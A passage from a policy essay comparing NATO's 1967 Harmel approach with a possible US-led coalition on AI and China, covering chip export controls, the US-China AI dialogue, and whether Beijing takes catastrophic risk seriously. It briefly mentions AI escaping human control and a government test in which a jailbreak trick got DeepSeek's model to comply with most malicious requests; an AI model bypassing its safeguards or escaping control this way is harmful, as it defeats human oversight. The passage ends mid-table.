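At their Warsaw summit in July 2016, the allies agreed to station four battlegroups in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. In the same communiqué they offered Russia "periodic, focused, and meaningful dialogue". Berlin Policy Journal describes this as an application of the Harmel method. The allies had set no test of Soviet conduct in 1967, but in 2016 they agreed that relations could not return to normal until Russia changed its position on Ukraine and carried out the Minsk agreements, the ceasefire deals of 2014 and 2015. Russia could therefore have talks, but not cooperation, without changing its conduct. This let the allies refuse to accept the annexation of Crimea without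 losing contact with Moscow. It also left NATO's ambassadors with little to negotiate, since Germany and France, not NATO, were handling the Minsk talks.

The battlegroups also show how the two tasks can interfere with each other. Each had roughly a thousand soldiers, too few to stop a serious attack. Rynning notes that NATO designed them to fit within the Founding Act of 1997, and the allies pointed out that the battlegroups were light and their troops would rotate. NATO let a promise about partnership limit its defences after the partnership had broken down. But the limit was less strict than it appeared, because the allies set no end date for the deployment.

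The allies again disagreed about what Moscow wanted. As Rynning described their positions at the end of 2016, the United States would consider détente only after Vladimir Putin's government significantly changed its behaviour. France was drawn to a gradual easing of tensions because it considered the threats from the Middle East and North Africa more urgent. On the first day of the Warsaw summit, President François Hollande said that Russia was neither an adversary nor a threat. Germany was "camping on Harmel territory", by which Rynning meant that it treated dialogue as following from Western unity.

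Germany's government was also divided, much as it had been in 1967. Chancellor Angela Merkel worked to keep the European Union's sanctions in place and agreed that Germany would lead the battlegroup in Lithuania. Her Social Democratic foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, invoked Willy Brandt and likened NATO's exercises in Eastern Europe to "sabre-rattling and war cries". Rynning thinks Steinmeier in effect saw the crisis as one of broken communication rather than clashing interests. The seizure of Crimea was consistent with either interpretation, since Putin might have acted out of fear of losing Ukraine and the naval base at Sevastopol to the West, or as a first step in recovering lost territory.

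Governments differed less in their actions than in their statements. France cancelled the sale of two warships to Russia, and Merkel, who in 2014 had rejected a permanent NATO presence in the east, later sent troops there.

### Two readings of the 2022 invasion

NATO's talks with Russia ended before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In October 2021 NATO expelled eight members of Russia's mission whom it described as undeclared intelligence officers, and Russia closed the mission. In December Moscow demanded that NATO rule out further enlargement and withdraw its forces from the countries that had joined since 1997. The allies refused, but at the NATO-Russia Council on 12 January 2022 they offered talks on arms control and military transparency. Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine on a far larger scale than in 2014.

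Critics of the Harmel approach can argue that its political half let ministers and voters go on thinking of Russia as a difficult partner, and put off rearmament, while the talks continued. *How Russia's war against Ukraine awakened NATO* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site European Pravda, gives this reading some support. It reports that after 2014 the alliance still saw Russia as a rule-breaker that it could bring back to the negotiating table, and that the alliance adapted more slowly than the threat grew. Germany is the clearest example. Its government backed Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia, a year after the annexation of Crimea, despite objections from Poland and others. In April 2022 Steinmeier, by then Germany's president, said that his support for the pipeline had been a mistake and that Germany had held on to bridges Russia no longer believed in.

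Defenders reply that NATO never properly applied the formula. The Harmel Report made defence the condition of détente, and by 2014 European defences had been shrinking for more than two decades. The Belfer Center's *NATO at an Inflection Point* says that after the Cold War NATO moved from territorial defence towards crisis management, from the Balkans to Afghanistan. It also says that the war in Ukraine has exposed "the costs of delay". In 2014 the allies promised to move towards spending 2% of national income on defence within a decade, but in 2021 fewer than ten of the thirty spent that much.

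The political half of the doctrine also had little substance. In *Managed co-existence* (2025), Stephen Evans, a former NATO assistant secretary general, and Adam Thomson, a former British ambassador to the alliance, point out that NATO has had no agreed strategic approach to Russia since 2014, and that the subject was "too divisive even to attempt". On this view, the allies met Russia after 2014 without a shared idea of what the meetings were for.

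Both sides think the allies armed too slowly, but they disagree over whether dialogue was the reason. If it was, the allies keenest on talking to Moscow should have armed more slowly than similar allies that were less keen. Military budgets do not show this very clearly. Canada took one of the hardest lines on Russia after 2014 but kept its defence spending well below 2% of GDP. Greece was on friendlier terms with Moscow and stayed above 2%, largely because of its rivalry with Turkey. Germany raised its defence spending by more than 13% between 2014 and early 2018, according to Berlin Policy Journal, though from a low base. Distance from Russia and the state of the public finances seem to explain military spending at least as well as a government's interest in diplomacy does.

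Cabinet papers would be better evidence than budgets. They could show whether ministers turned down a brigade to save money or because it might upset the talks, in which case the critics are right about that decision. The design of the battlegroups is the best public example of the critics' case, but nobody knows how many more soldiers the allies would have sent without the Founding Act.

Russian records could also show whether NATO could have prevented the invasion by acting differently between 2014 and 2022. If Putin's advisers told him that the allies were too weak or too fond of dialogue to react, that would strongly support one of the two readings. They may instead have expected sanctions and arms deliveries and thought Ukraine was worth it. If so, more NATO tanks in Poland might have mattered little to Moscow, because President Biden had said in December 2021 that sending American troops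 to Ukraine was not on the table. NATO's much larger forces in West Germany likewise did not prevent the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

The evidence so far supports the critics' claim that dialogue misled some of its supporters, especially in Germany, and the defenders' claim that the forces were too weak. There is much less support for the claim that dialogue caused the weakness. The defenders' argument is also hard to test, because anyone can say that a failed policy was never properly applied. To make it testable, they would have to say in advance how much defence is enough. NATO's 2% spending pledge was one such measure, and most allies were still below it when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

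Neither reading accounts well for Ukraine's own position. The 1967 doctrine covered how the allies should protect themselves and talk to Moscow, when almost every country in dispute belonged to one alliance or the other. In 2008 the allies promised Ukraine membership without protecting it in the meantime. More defence or more détente would not necessarily have closed that gap.

### How NATO treats Russia now

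NATO's 2022 Strategic Concept, adopted in Madrid four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, called Russia "the most significant and direct threat" to the allies' security and said that they could no longer consider it a partner. In paragraph 9, the allies remained "willing to keep open channels of communication with Moscow" to manage risks, prevent escalation and increase transparency. This is much less than the second task of 1967, which was to work towards a political settlement. An ally can support such channels even if it sees almost no chance of a settlement.

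The allies have not agreed on anything more ambitious. At their Washington summit in 2024, they promised recommendations on a "strategic approach to Russia" by the following year's summit. According to Evans and Thomson, some allies had already blocked a full strategy. In The Hague in June 2025, they committed to spending 5% of national income on defence and security by 2035, and cited "the long-term threat posed by Russia to Euro-Atlantic security". The Moscow Times' *NATO Declares Russia Long-Term Threat to Its Security* (2025) reported that the wording on Russia was milder than in earlier declarations and did not directly blame Russia for the invasion of Ukraine.

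The allies used almost the same phrase in NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026). They pledged €70 billion in military support for Ukraine for the year and did not mention dialogue with Moscow. Dublin City University's *Don't Look Back in Ankara* (2026) contrasts the declaration's six paragraphs with the nearly forty points of 2024. NATO (2026) listed Euro-Atlantic security, deterrence and defence, and support for Ukraine on the agenda for its foreign ministers' meeting on 2 December.

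The allies have carried out the defence task more fully than at any time since the Cold War, and in 2025 all thirty-two met the 2% target for the first time. But the political task has mostly passed to individual governments. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said in February 2026 that it was not up to him to advise allies on whether to resume contact with the Kremlin, and that the French coordinated closely with others (Hancock, 2026, *Up to Each European Country to Decide on Re-Engaging With Russia*). In 1967 the allies also left most contacts with the East to national governments and asked them to consult, but they had at least agreed on the settlement those contacts were supposed to serve.

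The allies' positions on Russia that Rynning described in 2016 have largely reversed. Evans and Thomson wrote in May 2025 that President Trump wanted a new long-term relationship with Moscow and would probably block a purely antagonistic NATO policy, while many European allies deeply distrusted Putin. Evans and Thomson expected little agreement on Russia before late 2029.

Moscow says it will not accept a dual policy. In October 2026 the Russian diplomat Natalia Fuzhenkova said that attempts to revive dialogue would fail until NATO gave up its policy of *sderzhivanie*, which can mean deterrence or containment. Kazakov (2026) reported her remarks for the state broadcaster's news site, Vesti. This may be only an opening position. Moscow set a similar condition for the missile talks in 1980 and dropped it the following year.

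Several people and institutions of standing still want NATO to combine defence with some form of engagement:

- Tobias Aust, a lieutenant colonel, proposed building NATO's next strategic concept on the Harmel approach. Aust (2018), in *Modernized Deterrence and Revitalized Dialogue*, won a prize for the best individual paper on his course at the NATO Defense College, but he was writing before the full-scale invasion.
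- Evans and Thomson recall the Harmel Report as a policy of "heavily armed strategic patience". They propose something less hopeful, a "managed co-existence" in which NATO keeps up its defences, reduces the risk of accidents and does not formally renounce the Founding Act.
- Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Institutional resilience is NATO's real superpower* (2026), from a German foundation close to the Social Democrats, calls deterrence alone "a dangerous long-term political framework". It recommends regular talks between senior officers and a strategy built on paragraph 9 of the 2022 concept.
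- Rebecca Patterson, a Canadian senator, wrote a report that a committee of NATO's Parliamentary Assembly adopted in October 2025. Patterson (2025), in *NATO's Future Russia Strategy*, considers stronger defence the only viable policy while the war lasts, but thinks that arms control may have a place afterwards.

Since 2022, supporters of dialogue with Russia have mostly argued for it as a way to prevent accidents, leaving a settlement to the distant future. The Quincy Institute's *Revitalizing the Transatlantic Alliance* goes further and supports broad negotiations, but through new organisations and in return for closing NATO to new members in the east.

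Recent evidence also supports the sceptics. The Estonian research centre ICDS (2025) reported that Russia was reforming its armed forces for a long confrontation and possibly a direct war with NATO, and that despite its losses its army was larger than at the start of the invasion. An ally that accepts this assessment has good reason to put defence first for years. It also has a reason to keep the telephone line to Moscow, because more soldiers on both sides of a border make an accident more likely.

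### NATO's language on China

NATO's leaders first mentioned China in a summit declaration in December 2019. The wording then became steadily harsher until 2024, after which China disappeared from their declarations:

| Date | Text | What the allies wrote about China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | London Declaration | Its influence and policies present "both opportunities and challenges" |
| June 2021 | Brussels communiqué | It presents "systemic challenges to the rules-based international order"; NATO keeps up a "constructive dialogue" where possible |
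| June 2022 | Strategic Concept | It poses "systemic challenges" to Euro-Atlantic security; the allies "remain open to constructive engagement" |
| July 2024 | Washington declaration | It is a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war; the allies remain open to engagement |
| June 2025 | Hague declaration | Nothing |
| July 2026 | Ankara declaration | Nothing |

The 2022 Strategic Concept remains in force and is the fullest of these texts. In it, the allies wrote that China's "stated ambitions and coercive policies challenge our interests, security and values". They listed China's hostile cyber operations, efforts to control key industries and supply chains, rapid and opaque nuclear build-up, and deepening partnership with Russia. They also offered to engage with China, "including to build reciprocal transparency".

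This resembles the Harmel formula only loosely. The allies called Russia a threat and China a challenge. They did not say what relationship they wanted with China, or claim that achieving it depended on strength. NATO has held occasional staff talks with Chinese officials, but it has never had a standing council with China like the ones it created with Russia.

The wording hides some real differences among the allies. The United States pressed for the tougher language in 2021. Straight after that summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that China had little to do with the North Atlantic, and Merkel said the allies should neither ignore the danger nor overrate it. In 2023 France opposed a plan for a small NATO liaison office in Tokyo, and the allies did not go ahead with it. In 1967, too, France had resisted extending NATO's political work beyond the treaty area.

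All the allies could accept the phrase "systemic challenges". A government that feared a war over Taiwan could read it as a military warning, and one that exported cars to China could read it as a complaint about subsidies and industrial policy. The language hardened in 2024 mainly because China was supplying Russia with machine tools, electronics and other goods useful for making weapons. This gave European governments a grievance about security in Europe, whatever they thought about Asia.

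The silence since then is hard to interpret because the last two declarations are too short to cover most subjects, and NATO is still concerned about China. When Rutte presented his annual report in March 2026, he listed China's military build-up among the dangers facing the alliance, according to commonspace.eu's *Mark Rutte presents the Secretary General's Annual Report 2025*. But a secretary general can say this without the agreement of the thirty-two member governments, which last agreed on such a statement at a summit in July 2024.

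## Which US-led coalition on AI exists, and what divides it over China?

The United States and its allies have no alliance like NATO for AI, and NATO has agreed on little about China. These countries work together through at least four groups with overlapping members, none of which has a standing council that can decide for all its members. The most powerful group controls exports of chips and chipmaking machines and has no treaty or headquarters.

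Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because it acts against human intent. Allied governments have said little in public about whether Beijing takes this risk seriously. They argue much more about trade, military power and spying, so observers have to infer their views on the risk itself from what they do.

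### Four overlapping groups

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and a handful of countries dominate their production. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of these chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung supply much of the fast memory they need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japan supplies other equipment and materials.

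In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It acted alone, but in early 2023 it reached an unpublished understanding with the Netherlands and Japan, which then both required export licences for more kinds of equipment. Neither country named China in its new rules. In June 2025 Taiwan added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its export control list. South Korea has been more cautious because Samsung and SK Hynix run large factories in China.

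These five governments can stop shipments by refusing licences, but each makes its own licensing decisions. The older forum for coordinating such controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia. Washington's main means of influencing the others is the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims that American export law covers many goods made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster's legal guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this claim still applies worldwide to advanced computing chips. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a further proposal, backed by some senators, to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. The proposal suggests that these allies do not yet fully match those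 restrictions.

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a larger group covering supply chains from minerals to data centres. By June 2026 it had 24 member countries, and 35 had signed its joint statement on AI, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads it, called it "very flexible". Its projects include $50 million for a logistics platform in Panama, a manufacturing curriculum written with Stanford University and an economic security zone in the Philippines. Germany and the Netherlands signed up that June at a summit where Helberg presented a pro-growth approach to AI instead of restrictions, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

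In November the United States and nine partners signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration. India was one of them, according to Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). The signatories planned five working groups on protecting sensitive technologies and infrastructure, but Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that they imposed no immediate trade restrictions. It is unclear how the partners will finance and monitor their commitments, which include a proposed $250 million fund, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Pax Silica has many members, but it has little to do with catastrophic risk, and a government could join for the investment while thinking that risk exaggerated.

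Nine countries and the European Union founded the international network of AI safety and security institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Their institutes test AI models together and compare methods. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its scientists can judge how dangerous a Chinese model is if they can get hold of it, but the network cannot order a company or a member government to do anything.

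The Group of Seven (G7) brings together the leaders of the United States, Japan, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and the European Union. In 2023 they agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. They can commit their governments politically, but the G7 could not run the chip controls by itself because South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands are not members.

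| Group | Members | What it can do | Standing body that takes decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and equipment controls | Chiefly the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Each government can refuse export licences | None |
| Pax Silica | 24 countries in June 2026 | Supply-chain projects, joint statements, working groups | None announced |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the European Union at its founding | Joint testing and shared methods | None; Britain coordinates |
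| G7 | Seven countries, with the European Union | Political declarations and voluntary codes | None; the presidency rotates yearly |

Only the United States and Japan belong to all four in their own right. The governments that can stop a shipment of chips are mostly different from those that have said most about AI safety. Britain, for example, has one of the strongest testing institutes but makes few of the machines or chips that China wants.

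### Two attempts at a wider agreement

France and Britain have each tried to bring more countries together on AI safety. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to support outside testing of AI models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed.

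Three weeks later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact". His office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says Britain will pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so Britain would be seeking signatures from both countries, neither of which has signed the Paris Call.

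Washington's agreement may be harder to get than Beijing's. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, President Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi risks little by calling for coordination when he can expect Trump to refuse binding rules, so the contrast is weak evidence about what Beijing would accept.

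### Which chips can China buy?

The United States lets China buy some good AI chips but not the best ones. Until January 2026, officials reviewed applications to export such chips to China with a "presumption of denial", meaning that they would normally refuse. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office moved to case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The exporter has to meet several conditions:

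- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- Sales to China cannot delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has to check the chips' performance before they leave.
- The buyer has to screen its own customers, so that a banned organisation cannot use the chips remotely.

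Few Chinese companies seem to have bought the H200. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that it was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that there had been "a paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not import, for example by paying for time in a Malaysian data centre. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences when a customer or its parent company was headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which took effect on 19 November, went much further. Exporters now need a licence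 to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to such companies. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see online.

Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s. The largest AI data centres have tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so the rule makes it hard for Chinese companies to train a leading model on rented American chips. But enforcing it would require officials to know who a data centre's customers really are.

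The bureau justified the rule by citing the harm that China and other rivals might do with powerful AI, including better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Chip controls might also slow a dangerous race or make a Chinese laboratory less likely to lose control of a system, but the bureau's examples all involve people using AI to do harm deliberately. An ally could therefore support the rule without taking a view on whether Beijing fears losing control of AI.

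The rule also exposed a quarrel inside the American government. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Bessent complained that the department had been late to restrict sales to the company. Tang reports that Trump suggested the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, Washington put off a defensive measure to protect its relations with China, the kind of harm sceptics expect from détente. Commerce's press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually describes the department's own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

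### What are Washington and Beijing discussing?

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed in 2026 after a May summit in Beijing. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported former American officials' argument that Washington could learn something from the talks about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This reason for talking holds even if Beijing is insincere.

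The United States and China held the first session of their dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to the Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi visited the White House, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), but the Chinese version of the announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI. Beijing soon called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*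 (2026)).

On 10 November Bessent set out Washington's aims for the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same article, when Trump agreed to the alert channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Bessent held that the two countries would keep competing while managing the shared risks.

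Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. This is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but he did not say how either government could check it. Xi spoke more generally, calling for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the market news site BigGo Finance, reported a wider agreement on guardrails, but Bessent's account does not mention one. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) noted that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

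The two governments had promised another session of the dialogue by the end of November. If officials held one separately from the summit, neither seems to have publicised it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The allies have no seat in these bilateral talks, just as they had none when Washington and Moscow negotiated over nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Governments have not said who will staff the alert channel or what should follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The allies therefore cannot tell from public statements whether Washington would pass a Chinese warning on to Tokyo or London.

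### Does Beijing take catastrophic AI risk seriously?

People who think China takes the risks of AI seriously can point to several years of official statements. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for systems of early warning and emergency response. A Chinese standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and expanded it in 2025. The framework covers the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that AI escapes human control.

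Some Chinese laboratories have made safety commitments too. Zhipu AI signed a set alongside Western companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set that December. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" that AI systems should not cross. The same month, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai.

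Sceptics reply that little of this binds anyone. The governance framework is guidance, and the tests that Chinese regulators enforce on public chatbots mostly cover banned political content and other social harms. Chinese companies also release the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once a model is public, its maker cannot recall it or stop users from removing its safeguards. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the comparison, but the gap is large.

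Sceptics also think that safety language serves Chinese diplomacy. When Li proposed the new organisation, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. That warning appeals to developing countries and is an argument against American chip controls, whether or not Li worries about losing control of AI.

Most of the evidence in Beijing's favour fails Kydd's test for reassuring gestures, because an insincere government could issue the same declarations and voluntary frameworks just as easily. It would be much better evidence if China held back a strong model after it failed a safety test, but there is no well-known case of this.

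The sceptics' evidence is also weak, because a government can fear a technology and still regulate it badly, particularly if it is more afraid of falling behind. The United States has no binding federal safety standards for advanced AI either, and American companies have also released open-weight models. Open release also makes commercial sense for companies that are short of chips and want foreign users. Chinese officials and scientists have clearly thought about the danger, so Beijing is not completely indifferent, but the evidence so far does not show how much growth or military advantage China's leaders would give up to reduce it.

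### How the allies differ

The allies have restricted Chinese AI products, citing privacy and data security rather than catastrophic risk. Early in 2025 Italy blocked DeepSeek's chatbot, Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. South Korea let downloads resume after the company changed its privacy policy, which the government would have had little reason to do if it had expected DeepSeek to cause a catastrophe.

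At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, France, Canada and Japan, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. The United States objected to heavy regulation, while Britain said the text did too little on national security and lacked practical detail on global governance. Britain had invited China to the Bletchley summit fifteen months earlier, and it now wants China in the Manchester Compact. It has fairly consistently treated China as a security problem that has to be included in talks.

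The Netherlands has more to lose from a confrontation with China. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of ordinary chips, because it feared the company would move technology and production out of Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned of parts shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order that November. The Netherlands also took part in the Pax Silica launch meeting but did not sign until June 2026.

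Southeast Asian governments have commercial reasons for caution. The November chip rule added licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, as well as Brazil. The bureau threatened import restrictions and stricter controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Washington applied the rule to Singapore even though Singapore is a partner and a founding member of both Pax Silica and the network of AI institutes. According to Tang, Singapore has investigated whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps further. Malaysia said it "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", but it was examining whether any re-export of the chips complied with Malaysian law. Both governments cooperated without saying that they shared Washington's view of China.

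The United States asks the most of its allies, but its own position has changed often. It announced a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, dropped it that May after protests from industry and allies, allowed H200 sales to China a year after announcing the system, and tightened the rules on remote access that November. Morrison Foerster sees a long-term trend towards stricter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". These changes matter to allies because a Dutch minister who gives up equipment sales to China cannot be sure that Washington won't soon let Nvidia sell China something better.

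It would be hard to rank these governments by their trust in Beijing, as Harlan Cleveland ranked NATO's members by their hopes for détente in 1967. The countries that sell most to China's chipmakers tend to be the most reluctant to tighten controls. Two Dutch officials may disagree about whether Beijing really fears an AI catastrophe, yet both want ASML to keep its Chinese customers. Their disagreement would be more likely to matter in deciding whether to tell Chinese scientists how to test a model for dangerous abilities, since a government that feared catastrophe would use that knowledge to make its models safer, while one that was pretending might use it to build a weapon.

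## Would a standing dual mandate suit such a coalition?

A standing dual mandate would suit a US-led coalition on AI less well than it suited NATO, though parts of it are worth copying. In 1967 the allies had forces that could stand idle while diplomats talked, and a council where they already discussed both military forces and diplomacy. The countries that control AI chips have no such council, and their main defence hurts China every day. Little published work compares the two cases directly, so this comparison is original analysis except where an author is named.

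### Chip controls and the cost of doing both

NATO's divisions in West Germany took nothing from the Soviet Union while they stayed in place. Moscow disliked them and spent heavily to match them, but it could still sell gas and sign treaties. Chip controls, by contrast, deny China something it wants for as long as they last, however it behaves. The closest parallel in NATO's record is the 1982 pipeline sanctions, which divided the allies until Reagan lifted them that November.

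Washington also treats its technical lead as a defence. After the Shenzhen summit, according to AsiaOne, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He may be right about cyberattacks, but if the danger is a system that nobody can control, a laboratory that hurries to stay ahead adds to it, whichever country it is in. Nuclear weapons carried some of the same risk, since more warheads meant more chances of an accident, but their builders understood what a warhead would do.

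In the earlier worked example, both problems raise *c*, the harm that defence and engagement do to each other. At a *c* of 1.5, only members who put the chance that China is sincere between 50% and 58% would still prefer to do both. The numbers are invented, but two dozen governments' estimates are unlikely to all fall within such a narrow range.

Some defences interfere much less with talks. Members can guard their companies' models against theft and protect power grids against AI-assisted attacks without taking anything from China. They could maintain both defences in full while negotiating, as NATO kept its army during détente.

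Chip controls might even help the talks if members treated them as something to trade. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to use the threat of "throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides. NATO did something similar in 1979, when it offered to bargain over missiles it had not yet deployed. But Washington imposed its main chip controls in 2022 without saying what China could do to get them lifted. When it allowed sales of the H200 in January 2026, China ordered few, so a concession of that size may not win much in return.

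### Who would consult whom?

In 1967, NATO's ministers assigned the report's follow-up to the North Atlantic Council, which was already in permanent session. No group in the AI coalition has a council in which members must consult each other, so nobody would be responsible for carrying out a mandate.

Leaving Taiwan out of a council would exclude the most important chip manufacturer, but admitting it as a full member would turn any invitation to Beijing into a dispute about sovereignty. Governments have worked around this problem before, for example in APEC, where China and Taiwan are both members and Taiwan takes part as an "economy" called Chinese Taipei. A group of officials would also be easier to set up than a council of ministers, and NATO's Special Consultative Group, which tracked the missile talks of the early 1980s, is a better model than the North Atlantic Council.

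American plans for Pax Silica would make a dual mandate harder. *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026) reports that Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June, only some of which belong to Pax Silica. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the officials wrote, urging governments to "choose deliberately". Countries that joined China's competing framework would probably lose their place in the American one. NATO's ministers, in paragraph 7 of the Harmel Report, asked each ally to "play its full part" in improving relations with the East. A member could hardly do this with China if joining a Chinese-led body meant expulsion.

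Even with a council, the leading state may prefer to deal alone, as Nixon did with Moscow. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what Xi calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In that account, AI is one of several subjects, along with trade, drugs and Taiwan. Trump could therefore concede on chips in return for something unrelated to AI, and the allies might hear of it only afterwards.

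Washington has also restricted its allies' access to American AI models. The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, defended brief curbs on foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, as meant to keep infrastructure safe. That may have been a good reason, but an ally whose hospitals or banks rely on an American model would want a warning before it loses access.

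The allies have some leverage. Washington kept Europeans informed about the Geneva talks because it needed them to accept its missiles, and it now needs the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment. They could ask for regular briefings on the US-China dialogue in return. Washington would probably consult them more willingly about controls than about the dialogue, because it needs their help only with controls.

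### How much time is there?

The Harmel Report called détente "a long-term process". NATO had time for such a process because the Soviet army was not vastly more dangerous in 1975 than in 1967.

AI is changing much faster. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models on a newer, harder set of tasks.

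The table applies that pace, and one half as fast, to three intervals from NATO's history:

| Interval | Months | Growth in task length at METR's pace | Growth at half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
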